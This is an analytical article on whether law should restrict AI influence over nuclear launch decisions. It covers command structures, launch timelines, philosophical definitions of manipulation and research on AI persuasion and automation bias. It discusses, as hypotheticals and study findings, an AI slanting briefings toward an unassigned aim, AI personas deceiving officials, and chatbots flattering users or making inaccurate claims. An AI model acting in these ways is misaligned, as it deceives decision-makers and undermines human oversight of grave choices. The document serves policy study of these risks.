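# Legal Restrictions on AI Influence over Nuclear Command Decisions

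## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and where AI enters it

Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and in each of them a small group of people, sometimes a single person, can order their use. Several governments have promised that a human will always make that decision, whatever role artificial intelligence (AI) plays in their armed forces. These promises do not specify what may shape that person's beliefs. A president or prime minister learns of an attack through sensors, software, staff officers and advisers, and in a slower crisis also through news reports, phone calls and documents that an AI system may have helped to write. Legal restrictions on AI influence over nuclear command decisions would limit how AI systems may influence the decision-maker's beliefs, whether the systems belong to the state's own forces, a private company or a foreign government. No treaty or statute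 yet appears to address this influence specifically. Any rule would have to account for who makes the decision in practice, what information they have and how much time they have.

### The machinery of command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These detect and assess threats, let leaders plan and confer, and carry the president's orders to bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. They must keep working during and after a nuclear attack. Many are old, and the Congressional Budget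 Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion maintaining and modernising them between 2025 and 2034. That rebuilding is one reason the role of AI in NC3 is now under debate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes this equipment from the activity it serves. American doctrine, he writes, divides the activity into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Planning and monitoring go on every day in peacetime, and they determine much of what a leader would see when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

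### Half an hour from warning to launch

Launch on warning means deciding to retaliate after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. It leaves less time to decide than any other case. In a separate paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the American coast perhaps half as long. The timeline below follows *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019), in which Bruce Blair, an analyst of nuclear command, works out how the 30 minutes would be spent. It is one expert's reconstruction, not an official document.

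| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options and makes a recommendation |
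| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, may consult others, and decides |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order against codes of their own and unlock the weapons |
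| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |

The president has about seven minutes here, which fits the estimate of "less than 10 minutes" that the Congressional Research Service cites from other analysts. The order of events matters as much as the total time. American warning doctrine calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. But on Blair's timing, the radars report only after the STRATCOM commander has begun or even finished the briefing, so a president could hear a recommendation when the only evidence is from satellites.

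The briefing can be done in one minute because planners wrote the options long before. A military aide stays close to the president, carrying a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM to draw up another. As many as a dozen senior advisers and commanders may join the conference, but Blair notes that some fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that the rest only listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander may even bypass the conference and make the first contact by calling the president's mobile phone directly.

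Codes protect the later steps. The president reads from a card known as the "biscuit", the war room adds authentication codes to the order, and the crews hold matching codes. These codes prove that the right person gave the order, but they offer no protection if that person acted on a mistaken view of the situation.

### A crisis that lasts for days

A president does not have to launch on warning. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early, so the president could retaliate after the attack. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked in government on the 2024 US–China statement about human control, points out that official policy confirmed this in 2022. Critics of launching on warning cite the false warnings of the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it within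 half an hour. Defenders reply that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both fast and slow options strengthens deterrence.

According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, most analysts now worry more about miscalculation or a conventional war that escalates. Vladimir Putin's threat in October 2022 to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine was this slower kind of crisis. Washington had time to work out a reply and let it be known that it would respond with conventional forces. The United States could also use nuclear weapons first, on its own schedule. In such cases, Shanahan observes, leaders may have days or weeks to decide.

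The time available to a leader affects how any legal rule would work. A duty to have a second analyst check an AI-generated assessment would do little harm in a crisis that lasts a week. In a seven-minute window, it might eliminate the option of a prompt reply, and a military that values that option would resist the duty. But a longer crisis also opens far more channels of influence on the leader, such as intelligence papers, meetings, calls from allies and television, and few of them belong to NC3.

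### One person or several

In the United States, the president alone can authorise nuclear use. Advisers can give their views, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

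Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compared how all nine nuclear-armed states assign the authority to use nuclear weapons. They found France and Russia closest to the American model, in which one elected president holds the authority. In Britain and Israel it belongs to the prime minister, though colleagues would probably share in the decision. India and Pakistan assign it to bodies that include several ministers. In China it rests with the Central Military Commission, the party and state organ that runs the armed forces, and in North Korea it rests with Kim Jong Un.

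Some of these entries are uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks a Russian launch probably needs the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, but acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether all three must agree. Sources also differ on Pakistan, which amended its constitution in 2025. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes an army chief with full command over the division that manages the nuclear stockpile, while according to a commentary in Asia Times, final nuclear authority remains civilian. Both accounts could be right, because managing the stockpile and ordering its use are separate powers.

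Under sole authority, the decision depends on the beliefs of one person under severe strain. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* points to the time pressure and psychological pressure on presidents, as well as Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and John F. Kennedy's use of strong pain medication. Human judgement is flawed even without AI. Shared authority offers some protection because several people must accept a false belief before it can do harm, but that protection shrinks if they all read the same machine-written summary.

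Even a sole decision-maker needs other people. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out, which many people share. Almost every nuclear-armed state claims to require two people at certain steps. At least one American submarine captain has indicated that they would demand confirmation and a justification for an unexpected peacetime order. A rule that shielded only the head of government from improper influence would therefore not protect the warning teams who rate the threat in minute four, the commander who frames the options in minute nine, or the launch crews.

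### AI in the official chain

The United States and the Soviet Union used software with fixed, hand-written rules in nuclear command during the Cold War. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) counts this software as an early form of AI. It handles predictable inputs well but unfamiliar ones badly. The systems now under discussion learn patterns from data, and the largest produce fluent text and analysis by processes that even their developers cannot fully trace.

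Older software is most established at the warning stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with thirty specialists, reports that rule-based AI already merges data from several command centres for early warning. Newer methods are starting to appear in limited roles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. It also describes proposals for software that would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor before its readings cause alarm. Such tools could make a mistaken launch less likely,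 and a blanket ban on AI in the warning chain would lose that benefit.

At a later stage, AI combines intelligence from many sources into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has announced plans to join data from satellites, radar and other sources and to find connections that human analysts might miss. The Pentagon's strategy for linking all its forces in one command network also relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate that network with NC3. Once the two are connected, an assessment that software prepared for a conventional battle can be used in a nuclear one.

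The workshop's participants rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier than warning or maintenance. Planners prepare the options from which a president later chooses, and they need to judge an adversary's intentions, for which little reliable data exists. AI's influence at this stage would be slow and hard to see. For example, an option that software ranked low may be missing from the president's choices months later. Dumbacher expects the current modernisation to introduce machine learning in only a few areas, including planning, early warning and the merging of intelligence.

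There is little public evidence about AI's role in the briefing itself. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) finds that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) see uses for AI in intelligence collection and in decision support, such as live operational pictures drawn from many sensors. Saltini adds that official documents are scarce and that much of the other information is informed guesswork, especially outside the United States.

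American commanders have grown more open about their use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of a July 2026 speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, cites two of their statements. In October 2024, the head of STRATCOM spoke of what AI could do and credited it with providing "decision advantage". By March 2026, a new commander told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and that they help staff interpret vast streams of data. Kimball also says that some advocates hope automation could help commanders, up to and including the president, make decisions.

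The STRATCOM commander's statement of March 2026 appears to conflict with Shanahan's judgement, made six months earlier, that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. This is partly a difference in definitions, since the workshop counted the old rule-based software as AI and Shanahan seems to mean newer models. The statement shows that learning systems inform the staff who advise the president, but because STRATCOM's mission extends beyond the NC3 network, it does not prove that such a system now operates between the satellites and the president.

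Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but some of the workshop's participants expected it to leave them less, because quick answers encourage quick decisions and lead the adversary to move faster too. The participants knew of no agreed American guidance or set of measures for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3.

### Routes outside the official chain

Shanahan considers general-purpose chatbots a more immediate danger than their distance from the nuclear enterprise suggests. US federal agencies have been piloting them for ordinary work, and their output can end up, sometimes unattributed, in broader assessments that later inform nuclear planning. For example, an aide might ask a commercial chatbot to summarise an adversary's troop movements and paste the answer into a memo. If a second office quoted the memo, the STRATCOM commander could mistake the chatbot's summary for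 the view of two offices. Nobody would have broken a rule about nuclear weapons or meant to mislead anyone. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make the error harder to catch. Shanahan proposes that officials be required to declare any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

A leader could also consult a chatbot privately. Shanahan documents no such case, though a private conversation would leave little public trace. This possibility deserves lawmakers' attention mainly because controls on military procurement would not cover it. The software would belong to a company, and the leader would use it as an ordinary customer.

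AI can also influence the decision through information that everybody sees. Shanahan and Dumbacher both warn of deepfakes, fabricated audio or video that could show a foreign leader saying things they never said during a crisis. A foreign state could plant a convincing forgery without accessing the NC3 network. Shanahan also warns of disinformation tailored to target warning indicators, public sentiment or a military's internal messages. Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's current commander, said in August 2026 that controlling information may become as consequential as controlling physical terrain (Breaking Defense, *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says*, 2026).

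### The forms a rule can take

A restriction on any of these routes could take several legal forms, which differ in whom they bind and how easily a government can escape them. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. One example is New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Customary international law arises without a signed text, when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty, as with the ban on directing attacks at civilians. A statute is a law that a national legislature passes, and it operates within that country's legal system. An executive directive is an instruction from a president or minister that binds the officials below while it stands, but the next office-holder can usually withdraw it. A political commitment, such as the US–China statement of 2024, is a public promise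 with no legal force, so a state that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. How much a text demands also depends on its wording. Congress placed a provision on AI and nuclear safeguards in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which is a statute, but worded it as a statement of policy about what the use of AI "should not" compromise.

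## What counts as influence on a decision-maker

A rule in any of these legal forms has to specify which influence it forbids. It cannot forbid all influence, because a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on reports from other people and machines. Influence, in the general sense, is any effect on what a person believes, wants or chooses, which includes both a radar reading and a blackmail threat. Philosophers have tried to separate the acceptable kinds from the rest, but their definitions differ, so a law based on one would miss cases that another would catch.

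### Advice, persuasion, coercion and deception

A person can influence someone's decision by changing the options or how the decision-maker understands them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate this with a car dealership whose manager wants the sales staff to work late. The manager might argue that summer evenings bring in more customers, or offer overtime pay. Both count as rational persuasion, because the staff get reasons they can weigh and reject. A manager who holds a gun to their heads is coercing them, because only one acceptable option remains. People under coercion still understand what is happening and why they comply.

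Advice is an assessment or recommendation that someone offers to help another person decide. The word describes a role, regardless of method, so the STRATCOM commander's recommendation to the president is advice whether the commander gives it honestly or slants it. The same is true of output from decision-support software, which gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations but leaves the formal choice to a person.

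Thormann (2026) cites the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A state that forges a recording of an enemy leader ordering a launch deceives those it convinces. A broken sensor may produce the same false belief, but it is not deceiving anyone because it has no intentions. The definition is awkward to apply to AI because, as Thormann adds, philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions.

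Manipulation is harder to define. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and treats deception as a special case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises the person's lack of full awareness or understanding, and notes that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. The two definitions can classify the same case differently, because a person can be able to reason without being fully aware, and the reverse.

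### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends parades the finest martinis in front of them. Another group, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight, quietly posts true articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group is manipulating, even though its influence is for the better, because people who can see an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. An influence counts as hidden when it defeats an assumption people could normally rely on, not whenever they don't understand how it works. A president may not know how the radar software works, for example, but might well assume that a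 warning summary mentions any sensor that disagrees.

Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. This definition does not require concealment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though the target often knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to open pressure either could not resist it, which makes it coercion, or simply acted on bad reasons.

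Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, presents a harder case for them, about Japanese propaganda in the Second World War. The Japanese promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew the promise was false, and the Japanese knew that they knew. The propaganda was meant to make white soldiers doubt their comrades, and it succeeded, leading the US military to withdraw the African American units. A nuclear crisis can have the same structure, since each leader acts partly on guesses about what others believe. A president might recognise a video as a forgery and still worry that an adversary's generals will think it is real.

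Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it ends once the target notices it. Governments would then be tempted to train potential victims instead of restraining perpetrators. A statute could avoid this by forbidding attempts to manipulate. Susser and colleagues themselves suggest focusing on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

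The dispute mixes two distinctions that a law should keep apart. Influence is covert if its source, purpose or method is hidden, and overt otherwise. It is manipulative if it exploits a weakness in someone's judgement, and rational if it gives them reasons. All four combinations are possible. A general who presents evidence openly is using overt, rational influence. A foreign service that anonymously leaks genuine proof that a suspected missile was a research rocket is using covert, rational influence. An adviser who taunts a president for weakness in front of the whole conference is being overtly manipulative, while a forged recording is both covert and manipulative. Of the leak and the taunt, a duty to disclose sources would affect only the leak, and a ban on exploiting a leader's fears would affect only the taunt.

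### Definitions that do not depend on intent

Many of these definitions assume a manipulator with a purpose. Susser and colleagues require that someone intends the influence to stay hidden, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's manipulator as someone who influences others intentionally. AI makes this assumption doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever increases purchases or votes for a candidate. The algorithm could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative if a human used them, even though nobody chose them.

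Klenk himself defines manipulation less strictly, as careless influence. A manipulator wants another person to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. The manipulator does not have to intend to mislead. A developer who adjusted briefing software until officers accepted its recommendations, and never asked whether the display showed them reasons to do so, would be manipulating them.

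Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation without reference to the speaker's state of mind. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have all the relevant available information and adequate time to think. It is manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Suppose an officer puts the chance that an attack is real at 30 per cent, but would put it at 10 per cent after studying all the data. A summary that raises the estimate to 60 per cent is deceptive, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but one that lowers it to 15 per cent is not, because it moves the officer closer to the 10 per cent estimate.

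This test would need adapting for nuclear command. Tarsney uses "available information" to mean what humanity as a whole can consult, such as the public internet, but the decisive evidence in a nuclear crisis is mostly secret. A legal version would have to refer to the information the state held. Investigators could apply the test only in exercises or after the event, because a president with seven minutes to decide cannot reach semi-ideal conditions.

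### Six test cases

This section uses the hypothetical cases below to compare these definitions. The cases involve protected decision-makers, the people a restriction would shield from improper influence. These are whoever holds launch authority and those who advise them, assess warnings or pass on the launch order.

- (A) A military system ranks strike options and lists the one with the highest score first.
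- (B) Software that writes a warning summary omits a dissenting sensor by mistake.
- (C) A foreign intelligence service uses AI personas, fictitious people generated by software, to cultivate a leader's aides.
- (D) A leader consults a commercial chatbot during a crisis.
- (E) A rival state openly sends AI-written messages to deter a launch.
- (F) An AI system slants its briefings towards an aim that nobody gave it.

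The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation or deception under four tests: hidden influence (Susser and colleagues), an induced fault in someone's beliefs or emotions (Noggle), careless influence (Klenk) and a misleading effect (Tarsney). These philosophers were not writing about nuclear command, so the results are inferred from their definitions.

| Case | Hidden influence | Induced fault | Careless influence | Misleading effect |
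|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ranked options | Only if the ranking has a hidden purpose | Only if someone means it to mislead | If the designers ignored whether it shows reasons | If it leads to a choice the person would not endorse |
| B: missing sensor | No | No | Not for a simple mistake | Yes |
| C: AI personas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the personas write |
| D: chatbot | No | No | Depends on the company's design choices | If the answers mislead |
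| E: open deterrence | No | If the sender wants to cause unfounded fear | If the sender ignores whether it gives reasons | If the messages mislead |
| F: slanted briefings | Only if software can intend to hide something | Only if software can intend to mislead | Perhaps, through careless developers | If the slant misleads |

Case C comes closest to a unanimous verdict, and most people would agree with it, since the aides falsely believe that they are talking to real people. But the effect test gives a mixed result, because a persona that deceives the aides about who is writing might still pass on true and relevant arguments about whether to launch. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) describes a scenario in which one country uses AI in an influence campaign to make another less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with a nuclear attack.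 If the threat was a false alarm, the campaign would push the leader towards the choice they would have endorsed with full information, but the leader's government would probably still regard it as hostile. A law based only on effects would not account for a state's interest in knowing who is trying to steer its decisions.

Intuition and definition differ most in cases B and F. Most people would call B an error, and it is also an error under the definitions that require intent. But the missing reading could cause a warning team to report high confidence in an attack when the evidence conflicted, which the doctrine of two independent sources is meant to prevent. A law confined to manipulation would not cover this case, but a duty to display conflicting readings would, without requiring proof of what the software or its makers intended.

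Case F looks like the most alarming kind of manipulation, but a court might find no one who intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and accept that software cannot manipulate, or say that software manipulates in a looser sense. One could also trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care, whom the law could then hold responsible. That last approach fails if the developers were careful and the slant emerged anyway.

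Tarsney's test would apply to the briefings themselves, but a slanted briefing would pass if it happened to lead to the right choice. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from harm in the outcome. A president given slanted briefings has suffered harm in the process even if the decision turns out well.

Intuitively, the ranking in case A is ordinary advice, since some option has to come first and human planners also tell leaders which one they prefer. But order and wording can change a choice without adding any information. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90 per cent survival rate than one with a 10 per cent fatality rate, although the two are identical. Some people argue that because a speaker has to pick one wording, picking it deliberately cannot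 be manipulative. The encyclopedia responds that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle a passenger to push a rival for a job out of the door. Case A would be more troubling if the software ranked the options by a criterion the president did not know about, such as speed of execution, and the president took the order as a judgement of overall merit.

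Case D involves no manipulation on most definitions, because the leader chose to ask and knows that the answer comes from a machine, so a rule against manipulation would not address the leader's reliance on the chatbot. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that people credit chatbots with truth-seeking and careful judgement, which adds to automation bias and could tempt leaders to hand over responsibility for a decision on war. They also describe agreements from late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defence work. A leader's private chatbot and the staff's official software might therefore run on the same model, in which case neither could confirm the other's answer. A rule about untested or undeclared sources would address these problems.

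Nuclear deterrence depends on messages like those in case E. A rival that openly threatens retaliation gives the leader a reason not to launch. Under the definitions of Susser and colleagues, this is persuasion if the leader still has acceptable alternatives and coercion if not, but it is not manipulation in either case. A prohibition broad enough to cover such threats would outlaw a practice that nuclear states rely on to prevent war. Using AI to write the messages changes little unless they play on a particular leader's known weakness, in which case Noggle's definition could apply even though nothing is hidden.

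### The argument for a restriction

A full argument for restricting AI influence by law needs five premises:

1. A decision to use nuclear weapons is irreversible, and very few people make it.
2. AI can materially change what those people believe or choose.
3. Present law leaves much of this influence unregulated.
4. States could word and enforce a rule well enough to reduce the danger.
5. The costs of the rule would be bearable.

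If all five are true, states have good reason to adopt such a rule. The first is the least controversial, since nobody can call back a ballistic missile, while a leader who waits can often still launch later. Nuclear states would be unlikely to agree to restrict only influence in favour of a launch, even though launching is the irreversible choice. Such a rule would leave their rivals free to manipulate a leader into not retaliating, and deterrence depends on the belief that the leader would retaliate.

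Chaudhry and Klein (2023) argue for the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief for the Future of Life Institute. They think officers would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported an enemy launch, and that missiles fly too fast for anyone to check the system's reasoning. They also warn that attackers could use AI to deceive or blackmail people in nuclear command. They extrapolate partly from automation in other fields. Direct evidence that AI can change beliefs also comes from other fields. For example, the 10,101 participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues discussed public policy, finance and health.

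On the third premise, Erskine and Miller observe that scholars and policymakers have focused on AI in the conduct of war and neglected its role in the decision to start one. This neglect does not prove that the law has a gap, since general rules on manipulation or foreign interference may already cover some of the cases.

The fourth premise can survive the disagreements over definition, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways around them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. The philosopher Anne Barnhill holds that, for many purposes, identifying the specific feature of an influence that people object to matters more than defining manipulation. The test cases favour Barnhill's approach, because a legal text can name the missing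 reading in B and the false identities in C without defining manipulation.

Enforcement is a separate difficulty. To measure misleading effects directly, Tarsney considers having evaluators compare people's beliefs before using an AI system, after using it, and after receiving full information and time to think. This would take thousands of hours for a single model, so Tarsney thinks it is unrealistic at scale. The method is more plausible for nuclear command, which uses far fewer systems than the consumer market, but volunteers in an exercise do not face the fear of a real attack.

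Whether the rule's drawbacks are acceptable depends largely on how much it forbids. Chaudhry and Klein want the United States to prohibit AI in the highest-risk military decisions or constrain it very strictly. A broader prohibition would also exclude more useful advice.

### The objection that AI advice can prevent a mistaken launch

Opponents of a restriction can accept that AI can sway a leader and argue that leaders should have it for that reason. Suppose satellites falsely indicate an attack and radar data has not yet arrived. An AI system that recognised the signs of a failing sensor and urged the president to wait could prevent a nuclear war. It could do so only by influencing the president, and a more convincing system might save more lives. On this view, a rule that weakens such advice to protect human judgement could lead to millions of deaths. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledge that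 defence agencies have considered using AI in nuclear decision-making to reduce human error.

The objection also has support in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, and many would accept that saving innocent lives can outweigh the wrong. If manipulation can be justified in such a case, the argument for allowing honest advice is stronger. Tarsney proposes defensive AI systems that would flag misleading statements from other AI systems and supply the missing context. Because these systems would also influence the reader, a broad ban could remove this protection against manipulation.

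The strength of the objection depends on how often AI would correct mistakes and how often it would cause them. Suppose, for illustration, that people without AI would wrongly launch in 1 per cent of false alarms, and that AI advice would prevent half of these errors. Over 1,000 false alarms, it would prevent five launches. But it would cause as many as it prevented if it led people to launch in about 0.5 per cent of the 990 cases they would have judged correctly without it. The fewer mistakes people make unaided, the more reliable the advice has to be. No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch, which suggests that the unaided error rate is low. But few of these alarms reached a head of government, so the record is weak evidence of how a president would react.

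The objection is strong against a blanket ban on AI advice but weaker against a duty to disclose sources, show conflicting readings and explain the basis of a ranking, since a good warning tool could do all of this. Even these duties would take up some of the seven minutes, and they might make good advice less persuasive. For instance, software could tell a president that nine out of ten warnings like this one were false, or that one in ten was real. A designer might choose the first wording because it makes presidents more likely to wait, and a strict rule against manipulation could forbid that choice. The rule could require both figures, but the designer would still have to choose which to put first.

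## How far AI has been shown to sway decisions about force

The argument for a restriction assumes that AI can materially change what people in nuclear command believe or choose. This assumption contains three claims: AI models give escalatory advice, people follow AI advice, and nuclear commanders would follow it under pressure. Each could be true without the others. For example, officers might ignore a model that recommended a reckless strike, or trust one that gave cautious advice. Researchers have tested what models recommend in simulated crises, and whether members of the public and military cadets follow AI advice. None of the experiments below tested nuclear commanders, so any conclusion about commanders is an extrapolation from other people doing other tasks.

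### Persuasion in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues, including defence and foreign policy, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes in which the model tried to change their view. They moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained.

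Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. That small effect is mildly reassuring about foreign messages tailored to a particular leader, but the models had only opinions and demographic details, and an intelligence service would know far more. A rival state would not need the best model, because extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

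The most persuasive models were also less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, roughly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. A president with seven minutes to decide could not check that many. But the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A law that banned only false statements would therefore leave the models much of their power to persuade.

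People can change their opinions without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two later studies, with 14,779 British adults, in which models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. Compared with a control group that talked to an AI about something non-political, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

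Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other method but was the least effective at getting people to sign a petition. The effect on signing appeared mainly among people who already supported the cause. If the same held in a nuclear crisis, AI would more easily push a leader who already favoured a strike into ordering one than convert a leader who opposed it. Signing a petition is a very small commitment, though, and the researchers paid people to take part.

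Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that AI advice had no clear effect on behaviour when the model was not instructed to persuade. Some of their 572 participants served as advisers. The others had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity, after discussing the decision with ChatGPT, a human adviser or nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that AI advice had no effect is weak, and a larger study might detect a modest effect.

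One possible reason is that the AI mostly went along with people's plans. It endorsed what the person intended to do in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did. A leader who privately consulted a chatbot might likewise find it endorsing what they were already inclined to do, which could still matter if they would otherwise have hesitated. The donation result also shows that a model's answer to a test question may not predict its advice to a person.

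### Accepting a machine's identification

A warning crew has to judge whether a missile is real, which has a correct answer, unlike political opinions and donations. Automation bias is a danger in this kind of task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

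Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that included a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who knew a little about AI seem to have relied on it more than those who knew almost nothing or a great deal. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7. Some of the people who changed their answers were following good advice, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

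In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to see whether soldiers behave differently. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. When the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for several differences between the groups, including accuracy in practice rounds. Military training may explain the gap, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

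The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials the researchers counted, while the cadets accepted wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9 per cent. Some of those who rejected correct advice may simply have been confident in their first answer. In nuclear warning, rejecting correct advice could be as dangerous as automation bias. A crew that dismissed a correct message about a failed sensor might report a false attack with high confidence.

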